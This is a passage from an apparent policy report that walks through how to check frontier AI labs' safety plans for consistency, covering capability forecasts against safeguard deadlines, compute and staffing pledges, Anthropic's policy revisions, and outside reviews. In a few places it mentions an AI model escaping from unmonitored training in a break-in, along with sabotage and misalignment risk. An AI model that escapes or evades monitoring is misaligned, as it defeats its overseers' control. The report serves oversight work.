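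The forecast may have changed since. On 10 November, almost eight months before the security goal is due, Anthropic announced that it had met its policy's threshold for automated research. Anthropic relied on expectations about future models, so the capability may not have arrived on that date. But the announcement is a good reason to ask Anthropic for a new forecast and to ask whether it will move the July date earlier.

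A lab can also improve its margin by slowing down. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that Anthropic will use the delay to strengthen security and improve alignment, and will extend it if it is not satisfied with its progress by January. Anthropic's strategy calls for this response when security is behind schedule. Anthropic could close the gap entirely by promising not to start the training run until it had finished the most important security improvements, but Amodei's announcement doesn't list any that must be finished first. Further training could also make existing models more capable during the delay.

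Outsiders would find the delay hard to confirm. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical newsletter article by Tech Trenches, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the day training begins. A commenter on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), a LessWrong forum post, wondered whether Anthropic had simply reached the point in its normal cycle when it works on models it has already trained. There is some evidence that the delay is real. Anthropic had told investors in a filing of 26 October that it was delaying a new model by more than a month, and Tech Trenches concedes that a false statement there would carry legal risk.

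According to La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo*, Anthropic has also adopted a 14-day waiting period before it uses a newly trained model for research on the next model's capabilities. Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. Neither period should count toward the margin for the security goal, because a thief could steal the model's weights even while Anthropic was not using them.

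### OpenAI's March 2028 target

OpenAI aims to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Fortune (2026) describes this as a system that could set its own research questions and run experiments with less human supervision. The Decoder reported that OpenAI first announced this target alongside a plan for an AI "research intern" by September 2026. OpenAI says it reached the intern goal on time by its own measurements.

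March 2028 is a reasonable date to use because OpenAI's plan should at least work if the company meets its target. A target is not quite a forecast, though, since a company may set one that it has only a modest chance of meeting.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) repeats the target but sets no date for any safety milestone. Version 2 of its Preparedness Framework has no dated goals either, so there is little to compare the target with. In the post, OpenAI acknowledges that it does not yet know how to get safely to full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors, and that it cannot assume safety work will keep pace. OpenAI has therefore given a date for the capability but not for solving the problem it says the capability will raise.

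OpenAI would answer that it relies on conditions, such as its safety reviews and its rules for Critical models, instead of dates. If it keeps to such rules, the capability can't come before the safeguard, so the margin can't be negative. OpenAI has some record of waiting. It writes in *People must remain in control of the future*, a statement of 30 November 2026, that it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September "at a real competitive cost".

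The conditions still don't show whether the safeguards will be ready by March 2028. If they aren't, OpenAI will have to miss its target or weaken its rules. It has promised to slow down or stop if it cannot make a system safe enough, so by its own account it should miss the target. A dated milestone for the safeguards would show earlier whether OpenAI is likely to face that choice. For example, if OpenAI wanted six months to test its safeguards for an automated researcher, they would have to be ready by the end of September 2027. Outsiders could see then whether the 2028 target was still realistic.

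OpenAI could start with monitorability. In the November statement, it proposes requiring developers to show that they have sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds, with the criteria for the first focused on monitorability. It also decided to publish its models' progress on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, which it treats as its closest approximation to a model's IQ. If it published monitorability results for the same models, readers could see whether monitorability was keeping up with capability.

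### Google DeepMind's warning time

Google DeepMind's 2025 strategy paper calls it plausible that developers will build powerful AI by 2030. The September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework has no dated goals to compare with that date, so a reviewer can't do the usual calculation from these two documents. The reviewer should search the company's newer reports before recording "no date found".

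Because Google DeepMind's strategy relies on safeguards that developers can add quickly, the reviewer can instead compare two lengths of time:

> Margin = time between the alert and the dangerous capability − time needed to put the safeguard in place

If Google DeepMind's models took five months to get from an alert threshold to the full capability level, and a safeguard started at that threshold took eight months to build, the safeguard would be three months late. Google DeepMind could make this check possible by publishing its estimates of both durations, without predicting the year either would begin.

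### OpenAI's 20% pledge

Whether a lab can meet a date depends on its resources. Suppose Calder has ten engineers and a list of 40 security improvements, each of which would take one engineer three months. The list is 120 engineer-months of work, so it would take the team a year. If it is due in eight months, Calder will miss the date by about four months unless it finds more engineers or drops some items.

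OpenAI made the best-known promise of safety resources in July 2023, when it set up a Superalignment team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, to find ways of controlling AI much smarter than people. It promised to dedicate "20% of the compute we've secured to date" to this problem over the next four years. Compute is the computing power AI researchers need for experiments.

Readers could interpret the promise in several ways. Suppose OpenAI had 100 units of compute in July 2023 and ten times as much in the fourth year.

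| Reading of the pledge | Safety compute in year four | Share of OpenAI's compute in year four |
|---|---|---|
| 20 units in every year | 20 units | 2% |
| 20 units in total, spread evenly over four years | 5 units | 0.5% |
| 20% of whatever OpenAI has each year | 200 units | 20% |

The words "secured to date" rule out the third reading, though casual readers may have remembered the pledge that way. The other two differ by a factor of four, and OpenAI could also have left most of the compute use until the last year. OpenAI didn't publish how much compute it had in 2023 or how much it gave to alignment, so outsiders couldn't check its compute use against any of the readings.

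In May 2024 both leaders left and OpenAI disbanded the team, moving its work to other groups. Leike wrote publicly that the team had sometimes struggled to get compute. Jeremy Kahn then reported in Fortune that the team had never come close to receiving 20% and that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly turned down its requests. He cited about half a dozen people familiar with the team's work, one of whom said the company had never made clear how to calculate the figure.

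That summer Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, described the pledge as at least 20% of computing resources for safety efforts "across the entire company". This description is OpenAI's best defence against the reports, because the team's own allocation would then be only part of the 20%. The 2023 announcement also said many teams would contribute. But the original promise was for superintelligence alignment, and "safety efforts" could include much more, such as filters on current products.

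The reports are fairly good evidence that the team did not get 20%, but they don't show what the whole company spent. The right entry for OpenAI's compliance with the pledge is therefore "not shown". The four years end in July 2027, and OpenAI could still publish a final account then.

### Resources disclosed in 2026

OpenAI has since disclosed more about compute, though not a total for safety. The 20% overhead that Constantin reported for OpenAI's new monitoring is separate from the 20% in the pledge. It covers monitoring models that OpenAI is already training, not research on how to align future ones. If the figure means 20 units of monitoring for every 100 units of training, monitoring takes about a sixth of the combined total.

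OpenAI also reported that after the Hugging Face incident, between 20 July and 6 August, most of its chip capacity for reinforcement learning experiments on Astra-class models went to runs meant to test safety and security improvements. This covers only one kind of work on one class of model for less than three weeks.

On 7 August OpenAI put extra restrictions on Astra, and in the following week the capacity used for Astra-class models fell by 59.2%. Capacity for other models rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the fall. These figures imply that Astra-class models had been using roughly a quarter of the combined capacity, and that the total fell by only about 2%. A reviewer therefore shouldn't assume that a pause on one model frees resources for safety, since the lab may use the chips to train another. OpenAI pointed this out itself and suggested that debates about the pace of AI should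 cover what happens to restricted compute.

Staff numbers are less clear. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team that assessed catastrophic risks from its models in July. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains. Regular headcounts, with notes on any reorganisation, would help readers judge whether the company had reduced this work or only moved it.

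Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that dozens of Anthropic's technical staff have moved to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and that more than 100 others will follow. La Nación reports that more than 100 have already moved. The reviewer needs the total number of technical staff to calculate the share who moved, since 100 people would be 10% of a staff of 1,000 but about 3% of a staff of 3,000. Diario TI also reports that Amodei presents these voluntary measures as experiments, so the reviewer should also ask how long the staff will stay in their new jobs.

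Anthropic also found and fixed more than 18,000 internal security problems. This suggests a large effort, but the count doesn't show how serious the problems were or how many remain. Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) that the company had always devoted "a substantial fraction" of its efforts to AI risks. He gave no number, so readers can't tell whether the fraction had risen or fallen by November.

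### What a lab would have to publish

To let outsiders do this check well, a lab would need to publish five things:

1. The dates by which it thinks each dangerous capability has a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of arriving.
2. The date by which each safeguard must work, and how confident the lab is of meeting it.
3. What the lab will do if the capability arrives first.
4. The share of its compute and technical staff devoted to safety, with a definition of what counts as safety and what the share is a share of.
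5. Updates to all of these at fixed intervals, calculated in the same way each time.

Calder could write of its weights: "We see a 10% chance of a dangerous model by March and a 50% chance by December. We are 80% confident of securing our weights by 1 February. If we are late, we will not start the next training run." A reader could quickly work out the margin and would know what Calder planned to do if it missed the date.

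The definition in the fourth item needs care because a lab can raise its safety share by relabelling other work as safety. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests, for example, is safety work, but it also makes the model easier to sell. It would help if labs reported alignment research, security and the running cost of monitoring separately. Even then, the shares would measure effort, not results, so a lab with a 10% share could be better prepared than one with 20% if it used its resources more effectively.

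Labs may object that publishing these figures would help their competitors. Exact amounts of compute might help them, but a percentage reveals much less, and a lab could round it to the nearest five percentage points. OpenAI published its perplexity results even though it considered them competitively sensitive, because it wanted a shared measure of AI progress. The same argument applies to the share of compute it uses for safety.

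## Judging changes to the plan

Labs often revise their safety plans, and a revised plan can stop following from the lab's strategy. Suppose Calder has promised never to release a model above its threshold without the filter. It now adds an exception for cases where a rival has already released a similar model with no filter. Calder explains that its filter achieves little if a novice can use the rival's model instead. This argument is reasonable, but it means Calder no longer aims to stop novices from building weapons, only to avoid adding to the danger. Calder should therefore rewrite its strategy too.

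The reviewer judges a revision in five steps:

1. Put the old and new texts side by side, and list what the lab added, weakened, moved elsewhere or dropped.
2. Write beside each change the reason the lab gave, or "none given".
3. Check whether the reason really covers that change.
4. Work out what else the lab would change if it acted on the reason, and look for those changes.
5. Apply the old text to later events, to see what difference the revision made.

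Most reasons fall into four groups.

| Reason | Evidence to look for | What else should change |
|---|---|---|
| New evidence | A test result or incident from before the revision | Every other item that relied on the old belief |
| Changed strategy | A new statement of the strategy | Every item that served only the old strategy |
| Inability to deliver | An account of what the lab tried and where it failed | A substitute safeguard, or a higher estimate of the risk |
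| Competition | What rivals did, and when | A way to restore the commitment if rivals improve |

Calder's reason for dropping its filter is competition from a rival that doesn't use one. If the rival later adds a filter, that reason no longer applies, so the new text should require Calder to use its filter again.

### What Anthropic changed in February 2026

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) called the policy a "public commitment" to hold back any model that could cause a catastrophe unless safeguards would keep the risk acceptable. This implied that Anthropic would pause if its safeguards fell short. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) contains no such pledge. The table lists the main changes, using a comparison by Williams and Freund for GovAI, an AI governance research organisation.

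| Subject | Before | Version 3.0 | Change | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pausing | An implied pledge to pause if safeguards fell short | Promises to delay in two situations that depend on competitors | Weakened | A lone pause could leave the world less safe |
| Security for much stronger models | Protection against state-backed thieves | A recommendation to the industry, and security research at Anthropic | Weakened | Very hard to achieve alone |
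| Models that can do a junior researcher's job | A written case that Anthropic had dealt with the risk of misalignment | No separate threshold | Dropped | None given |
| Radiological and nuclear weapons | Covered | Not covered | Dropped | None given |
| Existing protections against chemical and biological misuse | Required | Required, whatever rivals do | Kept | They proved feasible |
| Public reporting | Mostly on single models | Regular risk reports and a Roadmap | Added | An earlier report had proved useful |

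The implied pledge always had an exception. Williams and Freund found that in 2023 the exception covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. In the second version, from October 2024, Anthropic extended the exception to cases where any developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. A reviewer who compared only the 2025 and 2026 texts would miss this earlier weakening.

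Under version 3.0, Anthropic also starts from weaker safeguards and promises to raise them if it has a clear lead or its rivals raise theirs too. It used to start from strong safeguards, which it could lower if rivals didn't match them.

Anthropic's reasons support some rows better than others. To show how hard the security requirements were to meet, Anthropic cited RAND's judgement that its fifth security level, SL5, is "currently not possible". But the level Anthropic moved to its industry recommendations is roughly SL4. RAND's statement doesn't show that SL4 is unachievable, so Anthropic needed a separate argument for that.

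The timing of the dropped case on misalignment deserves a closer look. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic determined that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold that would require such a case, but wrote that confidently ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult". Two weeks later it removed the threshold. Anthropic may have been avoiding a requirement that was about to apply. The evidence against this is that work on the new version had begun a year earlier and that Anthropic published a sabotage risk report for Opus 4.6 anyway. It also added a threshold for sabotage, which its risk reports now cover. The fairest entry is "dropped, partly replaced, no reason given".

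Williams and Freund suggest that Anthropic may have removed radiological and nuclear weapons from its policy because it now thinks they are unlikely to cause a catastrophe on the scale the policy addresses. This is a guess, which Anthropic could confirm or correct in one sentence.

### Karnofsky's argument

Holden Karnofsky gave a fuller defence in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He had helped METR develop the idea of such policies in 2023. The aims were to make companies build safeguards urgently, try out practices that laws could later require, and build agreement about the dangers. He writes that a large voluntary pause was never a core aim.

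Karnofsky thinks a public goal changes a company's behaviour most when it is ambitious but achievable. One example was Anthropic's goal of stopping people from getting round its weapons filters. Engineers had to build the filters into live products and keep them cheap, while other staff dealt with customers whom the filters blocked by mistake and decided who should be exempt. These teams had different managers and priorities, and he believes they wouldn't have achieved as much without something like the policy.

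Staff generally understood that the next set of requirements would oblige Anthropic to protect its weights from state-backed attackers once its models reached certain higher thresholds. Its leaders saw a reasonable probability of this happening within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to build the protection in that time without pausing, potentially for years, or restricting the models so much that the effect would be similar. This goal therefore produced little urgency, unlike the earlier requirements. He compares this to a runner who runs faster when trying for a personal record than when trying for a world record.

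He also thinks a pause by the company alone would probably have backfired. The evidence about risk was still ambiguous, so a pause would have made the company look alarmist and helped its rivals recruit staff and raise money. He wanted to change the policy early because abandoning a rule at the last moment would encourage other developers to drop theirs.

Karnofsky's comparison of the two goals is useful evidence because the same company pursued both under the same policy and only one worked well. But he led the revision, and outsiders can't fully check his judgement that the security goal was unachievable.

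A critic who replied on LessWrong agrees with Karnofsky about feasibility. He says he repeatedly told Anthropic's staff that they could not protect the company from state-backed hackers, and that nearly all of them dismissed this. His account supports the decision to change the goal, but it is also a reason to doubt Anthropic's judgement of what it can deliver. The critic considers the revision a meaningful breach of a promise, even though Anthropic had always reserved the right to change its policy. Karnofsky accepts that the company was responsible for the impression that the policy was binding. The reviewer could write: "The old text allowed this change, but Anthropic had led many people not to expect it."

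### The assessment from GovAI

Williams and Freund at first reacted rather negatively to version 3.0, but became more positive as they studied it. They describe three options for a lab that cannot meet its own requirements in time. It could keep the pledge and pause, which in Anthropic's view would leave it unable to do safety research. It could keep the pledge and use the exception, which would tempt it to understate how much risk its models add. Or it could drop the pledge and explain why, which they prefer. They also welcome the risk reports, particularly because these cover internal models.

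They worry most that Anthropic is now more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. Breaking a pledge to pause would have caused a scandal, but Anthropic would attract less attention by publishing a report in which it admits the risk is high and defends the release. They are less worried than some other critics, partly because they never thought Anthropic was likely to pause. They also fear that other companies will copy the weaker commitments without the new reporting.

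Another complaint is that Anthropic sets its own goals and grades its own progress. Anthropic later addressed this partly in version 3.2, from April 2026, by giving its Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request outside reviews of risk reports and to approve the reviewers.

### What the reason implies

Anthropic and Karnofsky give somewhat different reasons for the revision. In version 3.0, Anthropic says it separated its own plans from its industry recommendations because of "a collective action problem". Karnofsky writes that he sees the revision mainly as a way to fix design flaws. He doesn't see the race to powerful AI as a coordination problem, because some companies would treat a rival's pause as an opportunity. The fourth step of the procedure depends on which reason the reviewer uses, because a lab can fix a design flaw by writing better goals, but a collective action problem calls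 for rules that bind every developer. The reviewer should use Anthropic's reason, since the policy has more authority than Karnofsky's personal post.

That reason has three implications. First, Anthropic should restore its stronger commitments if other developers adopt them, and its promises about competitors largely commit it to doing so.

Second, Anthropic should keep any commitment that would not make it fall behind its competitors. Williams and Freund suggest two that it could have added with little burden: a minimum level of staff or investment for its safety goals, and board approval before it deploys models above a certain capability level. Competition is also a weak reason for dropping the written case on misalignment, because Anthropic was already producing similar reports.

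Third, Anthropic should push for regulation of the whole industry. Anthropic itself says the recommendations would probably work best if third parties oversaw all the relevant developers. But version 3.0 weakened one promise about advocacy. Under the old exception, if Anthropic lowered its safeguards because of a rival, it would invest significantly in making the case to the US government for action. Now it has to describe its advocacy in a risk report, and only if it considers the industry's risk high and relies partly on marginal risk to justify going ahead.

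Williams and Freund's judgement that Anthropic was doing too little dates from early 2026, so a reviewer needs to update it. The February Roadmap included a goal to publish policy proposals by 1 July, with requirements that become stricter as risk grows. On 8 July Anthropic announced that its Advanced AI Framework met this goal. That framework focused on preventing the deployment of dangerous systems. The policy goals added in October cover embedded evaluators and the pace of development. The pace of development is much closer to the problem Anthropic used to justify version 3.0.

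In November, Amodei went further and outlined a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and control over the pace of frontier development. Such a law would bind Anthropic's rivals as well as Anthropic.

IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's $1.7 Trillion IPO Draws Protest Over 'Terrifying' Prospect of AI* reports that Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic researcher, wants the company to go much further and lobby governments for a complete ban on recursive self-improvement. The collective-action reason requires a serious attempt to get some binding rule adopted, though not necessarily that one. Anthropic could meet both October goals without such an attempt, just by publishing documents. A fair entry would be: "Partly followed. Anthropic now proposes rules on the pace of development, but its current goals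 do not cover getting them adopted." The reviewer could upgrade this if Anthropic backed a specific bill that would impose real burdens on the company.

### Applying the old rule to later events

The fifth step shows how much the revision mattered. Zinner reports that Anthropic determined in November 2026, less than nine months after version 3.0 took effect, that it had met its threshold for automated research. The old policy had a similar threshold, and by Karnofsky's account reaching it would have required Anthropic to pause or slow down unless it had very strong protection in place. Under that policy, Anthropic would probably have had to choose between stopping and using its exception.

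The comparison is inexact because the old threshold applied to a model's actual abilities, while the November determination relied on expected future models. The choice might therefore have come somewhat later, but Karnofsky was right that the old requirements could soon apply.

Anthropic delayed its next training run by at least six weeks, which is some evidence against the fear that it would never slow down without a pledge. But under the old policy, training could restart only once safeguards were adequate, while Anthropic now decides for itself when it has made enough progress.

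The delay also bears on Karnofsky's argument about what a lab loses by acting alone. Anthropic told investors about it on 26 October, and IBTimes UK reports that the company's stock market debut in November valued it at roughly $1.7 trillion. The short delay evidently did not deter investors, but a pause of several years would be a much harder test of their support.

### Changes described as clarifications

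Labs also describe some changes as minor, and the reviewer should compare the old and new texts before accepting that description. A lab's own list of changes is a good place to start. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, for example, has a section on policy changes since the previous report, including two updated thresholds and new rules on redactions.

On 10 July 2026 Anthropic changed the deadline for updating the public version of Claude's constitution, and called the change a clarification. The deadline used to be 90 days after a relevant internal update. It is now 90 days after Anthropic deploys a model trained on the updated text, internally or publicly. If Anthropic changed the text on 1 March and deployed the model on 1 August, the deadline would move from 30 May to 30 October. The new rule is sensible, because outsiders mainly need to know which text shaped the models in use. But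 it gives Anthropic more time, so the reviewer should record it as a weakening with a plausible purpose.

Version 3.1, from April 2026, clarified the threshold for automated research. Anthropic explained that the original wording could mean a doubling of either the rate of AI progress or researchers' productivity, and that it had intended the first. On the second reading, the 12-fold productivity gain that staff later estimated would have put Anthropic far past the threshold. The original wording referred to "AI progress", which supports Anthropic's account. Anthropic also settled the question before any dispute about a particular model, which OpenAI failed to do with GPT-5.3-Codex.

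In version 3.3, from May, Anthropic changed its threshold for novel weapons "to better track the threat model of concern". The threshold had covered models that could significantly help well-supported teams of experts, and it now covers models that could replace such experts. This narrowing worried Mowshowitz. A model that helped a team of experts succeed where they would otherwise have failed, without replacing any of them, would have crossed the old threshold but might not cross the new one.

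If the new wording describes the danger more accurately, Anthropic should use it everywhere. But in October, the Roadmap section dated 22 February still had the old wording. A reader of both documents can't be sure which description Anthropic's staff are watching for.

### The Roadmap's update log

Between April and October 2026, Anthropic listed twelve updates to its Roadmap, none of which moved a deadline earlier. Five record goals it considered complete, two add new goals, and one corrects a typing error. The other four are the later deadline for the constitution, a delay to a security project, a decision not to set a new goal on data retention, and the retirement of the alignment goal.

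A reviewer shouldn't read too much into four changes, especially since Anthropic disclosed them all and finished one goal almost three months early. But a running count of changes is useful because a lab can give a good reason for every delay and still end up far from its original plan.

#### The delayed security project

In April, Anthropic planned to finish the first phase of its prototype for extreme security by 15 May. This phase was a list of the necessary components and a preliminary estimate of costs and timelines. On 5 May, the company moved the deadline to 30 September, a delay of 138 days.

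Anthropic gave two reasons. It wanted to use the same resources to speed up its broader list of security improvements, which it thought would bring greater safety benefits. It had also become sceptical that isolated networks were feasible within the next one to two years.

The first reason fits Anthropic's belief that security depends on the weakest link. It also implies that the broader improvements should arrive sooner, but their deadline is still 1 July 2027. Anthropic may have completed more of them early, which it could show by publishing how many it had finished by May and by October.

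The second reason later became weaker. By October, Anthropic planned to run some models in isolated environments "in the near future". This suggests that Anthropic was right to finish the project despite its doubts.

#### Data retention

Anthropic has agreements with some customers to keep none of their data, which protects their privacy but makes misuse harder to detect. In February, Anthropic promised to analyse the problem by 1 April and "set new Frontier Safety Roadmap goals based on it". The details below this promise were looser, saying that within six weeks of finishing the analysis, Anthropic would either publish a new goal or announce that it was not setting one.

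Anthropic finished the analysis on 29 March and announced on 5 May that it would not set a new goal. It therefore kept the detailed version of its promise but not the summary. It explained that it had begun a major project to improve data retention for certain future models, and that the work would continue through other internal processes.

This is a good reason only if the sole purpose of a Roadmap goal is to motivate staff. Anthropic also publishes the Roadmap to show outsiders how its safety practices are developing, and an internal process can't do that. Anthropic promised to publish its thinking on data retention, so the reviewer should look for it and check whether it includes a date.

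#### The alignment goal

Anthropic retired its alignment goal, which included a routine check of training data and tests of its alignment arguments. Its reason for ending the check fits the evidence it reported, but it did not explain why it had tested the arguments less extensively than it intended.

Anthropic retired the goal 18 days after its 1 October deadline. In February, the company had written that its testing so far was too limited to count as thorough. It then did less than it had planned, so the reviewer should record that part of the goal as apparently missed and record the retirement separately. Anthropic's policy requires its risk reports to list missed goals, so the next report should show whether the company agrees.

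If Anthropic needs time to choose a better goal, it could at least say when it will decide. It gave a date for data retention but not for alignment. When it finished its first policy goal in July, it also promised a replacement without giving a date, and that took 103 days.

### OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's frameworks

OpenAI added its clause on rivals to the Preparedness Framework in April 2025. The clause resembles Anthropic's old exception, which Anthropic could have used if a rival was about to pass a threshold. OpenAI's clause applies only after a rival has released a dangerous model without comparable safeguards, which is easier for outsiders to check.

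The clause also partly meets the test for changes based on competition. OpenAI must keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's, so if the rival strengthened its safeguards, OpenAI might have to strengthen its own. But one careless developer could trigger the clause, even if all the others had good safeguards. The main protection against this is OpenAI's condition that the overall risk must not meaningfully increase, and OpenAI itself judges whether that condition is met.

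In the same revision, OpenAI moved persuasion out of the framework. Google DeepMind did nearly the opposite in September 2025, when it added a threshold for harmful manipulation. Both changes could be consistent, because the labs use their frameworks differently. OpenAI's covers only dangers that meet five criteria, so the reviewer should find out which of these persuasion failed to meet. Google DeepMind uses its framework to carry out the part of its strategy on misuse, and manipulation is a form of misuse. A new threshold also needs a test and a response, and the reviewer can look for the test in the company's reports on its later models.

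Google DeepMind's strategy includes the premise Anthropic later used, that safeguards against misuse substantially reduce risk only if all frontier developers adopt them. If Google DeepMind relaxes a safeguard for this reason, the reviewer should ask the company the same question about advocacy.

On 18 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it was rewriting its framework. Constantin reports that OpenAI thought the document, most of which dated from December 2023, no longer fitted the systems it was building. The early test results on Astra and the break-in at Hugging Face prompted the decision.

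OpenAI classified Astra as Critical two weeks after the announcement, so a reviewer has less reason to suspect that it changed its thresholds because a model was about to cross one. It would still be worth applying both the old and new thresholds to Astra to see whether the change affected the result.

The break-in implies some specific changes to the plan. OpenAI was not monitoring the model that escaped because, according to its chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, the company had underestimated what the model could do. A safeguard that depends on estimating a model's ability will fail when the estimate is too low. OpenAI responded by requiring its new monitoring for all reinforcement learning on models at least as capable as Sol. This is safer than waiting for a model to reach a dangerous level of ability, though staff still have to judge whether a new model is as capable as Sol.

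The reviewer can therefore compare the rewritten framework with version 2 on four points:

- whether it makes the new monitoring a lasting requirement;
- whether some safeguards apply before OpenAI knows what a model can do;
- whether it states when the misalignment safeguards disputed over GPT-5.3-Codex apply;
- whether it keeps the clause on rivals, and on what conditions.

The first two follow from OpenAI's reasons for the rewrite, so leaving either out would be a consistency finding. The third would settle a dispute that OpenAI blamed on ambiguous wording. The clause on rivals has little to do with the break-in, so if OpenAI changed it in the same rewrite, the reviewer should look for a separate reason.

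## Who can do the check and how findings are reported

Anyone who can read a lab's published documents can do most of a consistency check. More access helps with entries those documents leave open, such as a row marked "not shown" or a conclusion that rests on redacted evidence. But people with more access usually work under an agreement that limits what they can publish, so they can't always report everything they find.

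| Level of access | What the reviewer can do | What stays out of reach |
|---|---|---|
| Public documents | State the claims, fill in the tracing table, test the wording of commitments, compare dates, judge changes | Private plans, redacted evidence, what staff actually did |
| Questionnaires | Ask for missing reasons and unpublished items | Proof that the answers are true |
| Unredacted reports | Test the lab's conclusions against its full written evidence | Anything the lab left out of the report |
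| Embedded evaluators | Examine training records, monitoring and unreleased models, and talk to staff | Whatever the agreement excludes |
| Auditors and investigators with legal powers | Demand documents and establish compliance | Questions that the law does not ask |

### Public documents

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is a large review that relies mainly on public documents. The institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, gathered evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026 and sorted it into 37 indicators in six domains. Seven outside experts graded the companies in each domain, and the institute averaged their grades.

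The domain closest to a lab's strategy is existential safety, which concerns disasters that could destroy humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. Its four indicators are the company's strategy for preventing them, its monitoring and control of its own models, its technical safety research, and its support for outside researchers. Anthropic and OpenAI each got a D+, Google DeepMind got a D, and the other six companies got an F. The index's summary gives C− as the highest grade, but no company got a C− on the scorecard.

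The experts graded against absolute standards, so these marks measure adequacy. A lab with a hopeless strategy would deserve an F even if its plan followed perfectly from that strategy.

A single grade also combines several indicators, and each expert decides how much weight to give each one. Suppose Calder earned a B (3 points) for its strategy and an F (0 points) for the other three indicators. An expert who weighted all four equally would give it 0.75 points, a D−, while one who put 70% of the weight on strategy would give it 2.1, a C. The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so readers can't see how much the experts disagreed.

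One indicator, in the information-sharing domain, may count against a consistent lab. It records whether a company endorsed an October 2025 statement, organised by the institute, that calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely. A lab whose strategy is to build such systems carefully could hardly sign the statement without contradicting its strategy.

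The written findings are more useful to a reviewer than the grades. The Future of Life Institute reports that it is unclear which body at Google DeepMind can halt a deployment independently of the company's executives. Outsiders need to know who acts in order to check a commitment. The index also advises OpenAI and Google DeepMind to align their public policy positions with their stated safety commitments. A reviewer could add each company's lobbying to its tracing table and look for contradictions.

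Other recommendations are about whether a safety plan is adequate. For example, the index recommends that Anthropic reverse its retreat from pausing. A reviewer could agree and still find that the retreat follows from Anthropic's argument about acting alone.

### Questionnaires

For the same index, the Future of Life Institute also sent the companies a 34-question survey. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai replied, and the other four did not. Sixteen of the questions covered whistleblowing and only three covered the use of models inside the company, where much of the danger that OpenAI and Anthropic describe arises.

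A reviewer doing a consistency check can send a much shorter list, made up only of questions whose answers would change an entry in the tracing table:

- To Anthropic: "When will you decide whether to set a new alignment goal?"
- To OpenAI: "How low would monitorability have to fall before you stopped a training run?"
- To Google DeepMind: "Which milestone or test supports your claim that people can supervise models more capable than themselves?"

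The lab's answers are unverified, but they are useful because the lab can be held to them later. For example, if OpenAI named a minimum level of monitorability, the reviewer could compare it with the next system card. If a lab doesn't answer, the entry stays at "not shown", since a company may ignore a questionnaire for many reasons, including how many it receives.

### Unredacted reports

Anthropic's rules require outside review of a risk report only if the report covers a "highly capable" model, meaning one past the threshold for automated research, and is "significantly redacted". A report is significantly redacted if someone who read only the public version could not meaningfully decide whether to agree with its conclusions. The chief executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, the board or the Long-Term Benefit Trust can make that judgement. The trust can also request a review when neither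 condition applies.

The policy's main table describes this duty more broadly, as outside review of risk reports at the automated-research threshold, without mentioning redactions. Anthropic calls the table an overview, so the narrower rule takes precedence, but someone who reads only the table would expect more than Anthropic has promised.

It is unclear whether the duty now applies, because Anthropic's November announcement about the threshold relied on future models. If Anthropic's next report covers only models it places below the threshold, the policy would not require an outside review, though the company could still commission one.

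When a review takes place, the reviewer receives the report with only the redactions that the law requires or that Anthropic needs to preserve its legal rights. The reviewer assesses whether the report contains enough information, how good its reasoning is, where the reviewer disagrees, and what would reduce the risk further. The review must also cover whether the redactions in the public version are reasonable and whether they matter to any disagreement. Anthropic asks for public comments within 30 days.

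Two details limit how much such a review can help with a consistency check. Anthropic may divide a report among several reviewers by expertise, possibly leaving no outsider who sees how all the parts fit together. The outside reviewer may also receive the report up to a week after the board does, when Anthropic's executives have already approved it, so the review can come too late to affect the decision the report supports. Anthropic says it will try to move the review earlier.

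METR has done most of the published reviews. For a pilot in 2025, it received internal documents and written answers to its questions, and interviewed key employees. In March 2026 it reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, with access to the unredacted text. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which covers the February 2026 risk report, lists among its evidence five passages missing from the public version, a draft of Anthropic's internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions.

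METR questioned the conclusions about automated research in both the February and August reports. Its doubts were about the strength of Anthropic's evidence, so they could not have come from a tracing table. No one asked METR whether Anthropic's goals covered everything its strategy needs.

Anthropic also commissions an outside review of its procedures about once a year. Under the policy, this review covers "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes", so Anthropic could pass it without having an alignment goal. A reviewer could confirm, for instance, that Anthropic published its risk reports on schedule and that the board approved changes to the policy.

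Other labs have opened their records on narrower terms. The four companies in METR's early 2026 pilot each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning. METR wrote a private report for each company and one public report, which could include only the non-public facts that the companies approved.

### Embedded evaluators

Even an unredacted report includes only what the lab chose to write down. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) adds that outside testers have often received only the final version of a model, shortly before release. The behaviour behind the Hugging Face attack arose much earlier in development, so tests of a final version could not have detected it. Many risks also depend on a company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every internal use of a model.

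On 12 September 2026 Amodei pledged to give independent evaluators inside Anthropic access like that of an employee. Altman pledged the same for OpenAI.

#### Anthropic and METR

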